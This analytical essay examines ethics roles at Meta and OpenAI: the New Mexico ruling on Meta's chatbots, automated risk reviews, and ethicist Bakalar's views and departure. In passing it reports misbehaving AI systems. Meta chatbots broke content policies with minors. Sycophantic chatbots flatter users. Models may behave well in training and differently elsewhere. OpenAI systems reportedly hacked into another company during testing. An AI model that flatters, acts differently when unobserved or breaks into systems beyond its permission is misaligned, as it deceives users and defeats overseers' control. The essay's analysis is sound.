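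In March, one employee reportedly wrote that they had "pushed hard" for a way for parents to turn the chatbots off, but that the leaders of generative AI had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. Meanwhile, colleagues were working on romantic chatbots that under-18s would be allowed to use. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, also thought Meta's approach to sexualised companions was unwise. Horwitz had earlier reported, citing two people, that Zuckerberg scolded product managers in 2024 for moving too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta had no comment.

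This evidence is suggestive but second-hand. The filing contained no messages by Zuckerberg, and the account of his decision on parental controls comes from an employee repeating what managers had said. Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking" documents, and said that even these showed Zuckerberg wanting to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users. Both his claim and the employee's account could be true. A week before the filing became public, Meta had suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters until it finished building parental controls, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*.

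Reuters does not mention the chief ethicist in its account of the filing. The omission is weak evidence that the ethicist stayed out of the argument, because the state chose which messages to submit and several of the employees quoted are anonymous.

Meta lost the case. In March 2026 a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, $375 million in total. In August, New Mexico's First Judicial District Court ruled in *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) that Meta's platforms were also a public nuisance and ordered the company to pay another $567 million, mostly to fund treatment for young people.

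Most of the ruling is about features such as recommendations and notifications, but Judge Bryan Biedscheid was scathing about the chatbots. He wrote that Meta had spent much of the trial explaining how often teenagers evade its age checks, and then "expressed exasperated surprise" that they did not use chatbots as instructed. He ordered Meta to prevent romantic or sexualised conversations between its chatbots and users under 18, and to stop adults from simulating such conversations with minors. The order covers only New Mexico and sets no deadline, and Meta said it would appeal, as Huamani and Schuettler (2026) reported in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*.

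The order on chatbots does not establish who at Meta had allowed these conversations. Better rules alone would not have been enough. NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* reports that Damon McCoy, a professor at New York University and an expert witness for the state, cited Meta's own tests, in which chatbots broke its content policies up to 67% of the time. That was the worst result, and the usual rate may have been much lower.

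### Reviews without reviewers

In 2025 Meta also planned to automate much of its approval work. WFDD's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* reports that the company wanted AI to replace people in assessing the privacy and social risks of its products, and that current and former employees feared software would make difficult judgements about harm.

Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji rightly point out that if Meta trains an AI reviewer on its past decisions, the reviewer will learn the threshold implied by those decisions, which include the approval of the chatbot rules. Their broader claim that AI can only repeat patterns from earlier reviews, and so cannot identify new risks, is too strong, because a language model can point out dangers that no earlier reviewer wrote down. They also warn that automation removes employees who might push back or become whistleblowers. The messages in the New Mexico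 case exist because people such as Sinha and Davis put their objections in writing.

### Approval and power

If Meta needed the chief ethicist's consent to issue the standards, the ethicist had the power to block them, and so shared in the decision and the responsibility for it. Otherwise, the approval shows only that Meta consulted the ethicist.

The New Mexico messages make the second possibility more likely, at least for large decisions. The head of global policy could not change Meta's approach to companions, and safety staff reportedly could not get parental controls. A chief ethicist with no known veto would probably have done no better. But an objection might well have been enough to change a single passage in a long document.

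Outsiders also see only the final rules, so they can't tell whether the ethicist had worse passages removed before approving them. Better evidence would be a draft with the ethicist's comments, or a record of a launch that Meta delayed because the ethicist refused to approve it, but Meta has published neither.

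## What did Bakalar do and argue at OpenAI?

OpenAI has published even less than Meta about what its ethicist did. Bakalar joined in August 2025 as AI ethics lead, and her Princeton University biography lists her on the company's technical staff. A person familiar with the role told the Financial Times that she mainly worked on ethical approaches to developing models, how people interact with AI, and the debate over machine consciousness. No OpenAI paper or policy seems to carry her name, so it is unclear what her work led to. Her opinions are easier to trace, because she shared them in a talk, a video interview and a long public discussion during the year.

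Bakalar gave the talk at Princeton on 23 September 2025. Princeton did not record it, and only the abstract remains. In it she argues that AI ethics has to move beyond "manifestos and memos" into the plans, measurements and incident procedures that companies use every day. Her three pillars are "principled clarity", "pragmatic instrumentation" and "participatory accountability". She doesn't define them in the abstract, but they seem to mean deciding clearly what to protect, turning that into criteria that staff can apply, and answering to a wide range of people for the results.

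As a hypothetical example, a company might decide that its chatbot should not make people dependent on it. It could count the users who talk to the chatbot for more than four hours a day, hold back any update that raises that number by 10%, and let outsiders challenge both thresholds. The cost ratio in the 2021 fairness paper similarly made a value choice explicit.

Bakalar also promised to discuss "real tensions", such as the one between openness and preventing misuse. Publishing a model lets independent researchers look for faults, but also lets criminals remove the safeguards. She wanted companies to document how they decide such cases under uncertainty, so that the decisions are "defensible, iterative and scalable". Outsiders have no such record for Meta's Content Risk Standards. Documentation helps people find bad decisions, but does not ensure that the decisions are good.

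### Who should choose the values?

In *Who Decides AI's Values?*, a video IE Insights published in March 2026, Bakalar says that one person with a multibillion-dollar company should not get to dictate what is right for everyone. She wants academics, civil society, regulators, users and engineers to take part in deciding. She expects a sense of direction rather than an exact consensus, and expects that direction to change as views and technology change.

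One method she mentions is the deliberative poll. The organisers choose a representative sample of the public, give them balanced information, and let them question experts and argue with each other before asking what they think. Unlike an ordinary poll, it is meant to show what people would believe after some thought rather than what they believe now.

OpenAI had tried something simpler in *Collective alignment* (2025), which came out the month Bakalar joined and does not list her as a contributor. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several contentious prompts. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rules for how its models should behave. The people's and the model's rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy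 theories and pseudoscience.

The 80% is a little less reassuring than it looks. The ranking model had already been trained on data about human preferences, so its rankings may sometimes have matched people's for reasons unrelated to the rules. Participants also judged each case in isolation so, as OpenAI points out, they could judge erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance.

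OpenAI chose the prompts, adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not check the final proposals with the participants. A deliberative poll would probably produce better advice from the public, but OpenAI would still decide what to do unless it promised beforehand to follow the result, or at least to explain publicly why it had not. Bakalar does not address this in the video, but at Swarthmore College in April she expressed doubt that a company can make a platform democratic just by asking for user input, which may be shallow.

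### When values conflict

At Swarthmore, Bakalar warned against building a single ethic into AI models. According to The Swarthmore Phoenix, she wanted models to internalise "a lot of different values" and to learn that there are many ways of making decisions about them. This is value pluralism, the view that there are several real values and that no single principle settles how they rank. It doesn't imply that anything goes, and Bakalar added that some things "might actually be just bad".

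A woman might ask a chatbot whether to move her father, who has dementia, into a nursing home. She is exhausted, but he has begged to stay in his house. A model that only added up happiness might recommend the home. A pluralist model would take into account her health, his wishes and any promises she has made to him, and point out that she will lose something whatever she does. This is better advice, and the chatbot can leave the decision to her.

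But suppose the father asks the same chatbot how to switch off the alarm she has put on the front door. The chatbot has to explain or refuse. Pluralism rules out treating his freedom or his safety as worthless, but it doesn't determine which should take priority, so a model needs something more to decide.

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes OpenAI's main answer, a "chain of command". Each instruction has a level of authority, and when two conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. Nobody can override the hard rules, which are mostly prohibitions, such as the one on helping someone make a bomb. Below them are defaults that developers and users can change. For example, the chatbot should not abuse users by default, but it should generally insult a user who asks it to. For grey areas there are lists of considerations and worked examples. One list, on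 side effects, favours actions that the model can reverse. In the door alarm case, it would probably favour refusing, because the father can ask again tomorrow but may not survive a walk along a main road at night.

The chain of command determines whose instructions take priority, but people at OpenAI choose between values earlier, when they write the rules. In one of their examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the chatbot should help without first demanding an ethical justification. This puts the user's freedom ahead of any duty to discourage smoking, though another pluralist could reasonably have decided the other way.

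OpenAI revises the rules and compares them to a constitution that needs case law, so the order of authority is not permanent and does not cover every conflict. This weakens an objection that a strict pluralist might raise, that any fixed order of authority brings back the ranking that pluralism rejects.

A commenter on The Swarthmore Phoenix raised a different objection, that language models understand nothing and so cannot internalise values. For the father and daughter, it matters more whether the model behaves well in new situations, which testers can check without settling what understanding is. The objection still raises a practical concern, because OpenAI acknowledges that a model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently elsewhere.

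### What do users really want?

Companies often test chatbots by asking users which answer they prefer. Bakalar told the Swarthmore audience that such tests measure expressed preferences (what people click on or say they want), which may differ from actual preferences (what they want on reflection).

When Jonny Thakkar, the political scientist who led the discussion, brought up chatbots that flatter their users, Bakalar replied that people tend to push back once they realise the praise is fake. That only helps with flattery they notice. Users who miss it may rate the flattering answer higher, and a company that trains its model on those ratings will then get more flattery.

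But if clicks and ratings are unreliable, somebody has to decide what users prefer. A company that claims to know better than its users can justify almost anything. The developers of Charlie, a fictional diabetes app, justified showing some patients less of the scientific disagreement about their disease this way.

The best evidence is probably the user's own later judgement. Suppose a man talks to a chatbot until 2 a.m. every night and rates each conversation highly. The company could ask him a week later whether he is glad he stayed up, or let him set a limit in advance, and both options leave the decision to him. If the company cuts him off because it thinks he needs sleep, it is acting on its own view of what is good for him. That may be right for a child or someone in danger, but the company needs a better justification than the claim that he would really want it.

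OpenAI has publicly committed itself to optimising answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". It still has to decide which time is beneficial, and it has a financial interest in a generous answer. Advertising makes that interest larger. Zoë Hitzig, who worked on ethics and policy questions at OpenAI, resigned over the company's experiments with advertising in ChatGPT, according to City AM's *Should we be worried that AI’s referees are leaving the pitch?*

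### Responsibility for machines

Bakalar doubted that companies usually design harmful features on purpose. She told Thakkar that the amount of randomness involved "may be more terrifying" than malice. She also argued that "non-choices are [still] choices". This is wrong if taken literally, since people can't have chosen an answer to a question they never considered, but it works better as a claim about responsibility. If a chatbot stores every conversation for ever because nobody thought about deleting any, the company is still responsible, since it built the system and could have checked.

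She also rejected the idea that a superintelligent AI would have a "supermorality", because in her view intelligence and morality are not "particularly well correlated". The same reader disagreed, arguing that morality is a product of intelligence, which is why humans have moral systems and sharks do not. Both could be right. Moral reasoning may require some intelligence without steadily improving as intelligence increases, and a clever fraudster can understand why fraud is wrong and still commit it. OpenAI takes a position close to Bakalar's, arguing that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where there are objective tests of success, but cannot by itself settle ethical trade-offs.

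A moral realist, who believes there are moral facts, might answer that a better reasoner should discover more of them. Even then, the reasoner would have to care about what it discovered.

Bakalar warned against "granting moral agency" to AI, which would mean treating it as something people can fairly hold responsible for its actions. Moral agency is different from consciousness. A baby can feel pain, for example, but nobody blames it for crying. Her warning therefore leaves open whether an AI system could be conscious or deserve care. She seems to have published no view on that question, although it was part of her job.

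Bakalar feared that treating AI as a moral agent would make people feel less responsible. This is a good reason to distrust a company that blames its software, but it does not show that AI could never be a moral agent. Responsibility can also be shared. An employer can be liable for an employee's actions while the employee is also to blame. The Financial Times reported that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI admitted its systems had hacked into another company during testing. By Bakalar's reasoning, the people who built and tested those systems should answer for the break-in, however independently the systems acted.

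### Slower, but not too slow

Bakalar said at Swarthmore that "we do better when we go a little bit more slowly" because people then have time to check for "scary stuff" and ask why they are building something. But in the video, published five weeks earlier, she called opportunity cost the biggest risk. She feared that people focused on human extinction would pull back from AI, as they had from nuclear energy, and that people AI could have helped would lose out.

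Supporting three more months of testing is compatible with opposing a ban. Bakalar also said at Swarthmore that she worried less about the "destruction of all humans" than about the "deterioration of parts of what we consider humanity". Her example was GPS, which makes navigation easier but causes people to lose old skills and some connection with their surroundings. Such losses hardly justify stopping AI development, but they are a reason to think carefully about each use of AI.

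Delay has an opportunity cost too, however, so "a little bit more slowly" needs a measure. Suppose a delay of d months costs B in lost benefits each month and lowers the probability of a harm of size H by Δp. The delay is worthwhile if

Δp × H > B × d

Suppose a medical AI system would save 1,000 lives a month. Delaying it three months for testing would mean 3,000 more deaths. If a hidden fault could kill 300,000 people, testing is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of that by more than one percentage point. If the worst outcome is the death of all eight billion people, lowering its chance by about one in 2.7 million is enough.

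People who put catastrophic risk first can answer Bakalar mainly by pointing out that most delayed benefits still arrive, though too late for some patients, whereas extinction is permanent and ends all later benefits. They can also cite her own claim that superintelligence does not bring moral judgement. If that is true, nobody can rely on a superintelligent system to treat people well.

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), thought the company was making the opposite mistake from the one Bakalar feared. He resigned, complaining that products had come before safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

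If H is large enough, however, almost any chance of reducing the risk would justify repeated delays. The argument therefore depends on what each delay achieves. Δp is zero if nobody uses the time for testing, and it may be negative if a less careful competitor takes the lead. Bakalar said that fear of such competitors drives many decisions in the industry, because companies believe someone else will do the same thing faster and perhaps "a lot worse". She called these "serious collective-action problems".

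Her nuclear comparison is only partly convincing. Where countries burned coal instead of building reactors, air pollution killed people who got much less attention than the victims of reactor accidents. But high construction costs also held nuclear power back, and no reactor accident could have killed everyone. The comparison works only if AI couldn't kill everyone either, which is what the two sides disagree about.

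Governments could solve the collective-action problem by slowing every company down at once. At Swarthmore, Bakalar was pessimistic about this. She said regulators act slowly, their fines have little effect on large companies, and Congress was unwilling to regulate AI. The reader hinted that her employer had lobbied against regulation, and also pointed out that some members of Congress had proposed a moratorium on data centres.

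The New Mexico case against Meta took more than two years to reach a verdict, which supports her complaint about speed. But governments have since done more than her remarks suggested they would. By July, 42 state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026). Concern about AI hacking also led the US government to restrict the release of powerful models.

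In August OpenAI said it would unilaterally slow the development of Astra, then an unreleased model, to strengthen its internal security. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*, the company could not rule out that Astra would reach its highest level of concern for hacking ability. Slowing down in response to a specific danger is much easier to justify than slowing down from a general preference for caution. Bakalar had already left, and nothing published connects her to the decision.

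### The departure

Bakalar left OpenAI in July 2026 without a public announcement, and the Financial Times first reported her departure on 11 August. She declined to comment, and neither she nor the company has given a reason. The person familiar with her role said that she had been the only dedicated ethicist at OpenAI and that there was no replacement.

A spokesperson thanked Bakalar and said that AI ethics "doesn't live with one owner or team at OpenAI", because several research teams build ethical considerations into the models. The Model Spec is some evidence for this. Dozens of employees have written parts of it, anyone at the company can propose changes, and people from several departments approve the final version.

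Bakalar had said something similar at a recent AI conference, according to the Financial Times. She told the audience that ethics was "everyone's responsibility" and that no AI developer should rely on a single employee as its "moral centre". But her own job was to lead the ethics work. A company could follow her advice against leaving ethics to one specialist and still employ one or several.

OpenAI applied similar reasoning to safety in July, when it put its safety teams under a research leader, Mia Glaese. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that this would give the teams an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Critics said that safety staff who report to research have less power to delay or block a product.

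According to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), several safety leaders left around the same time, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams. Tom's Guide rightly warns against assuming they left for the same reason. As of early December 2026, Bakalar does not seem to have announced a new position.
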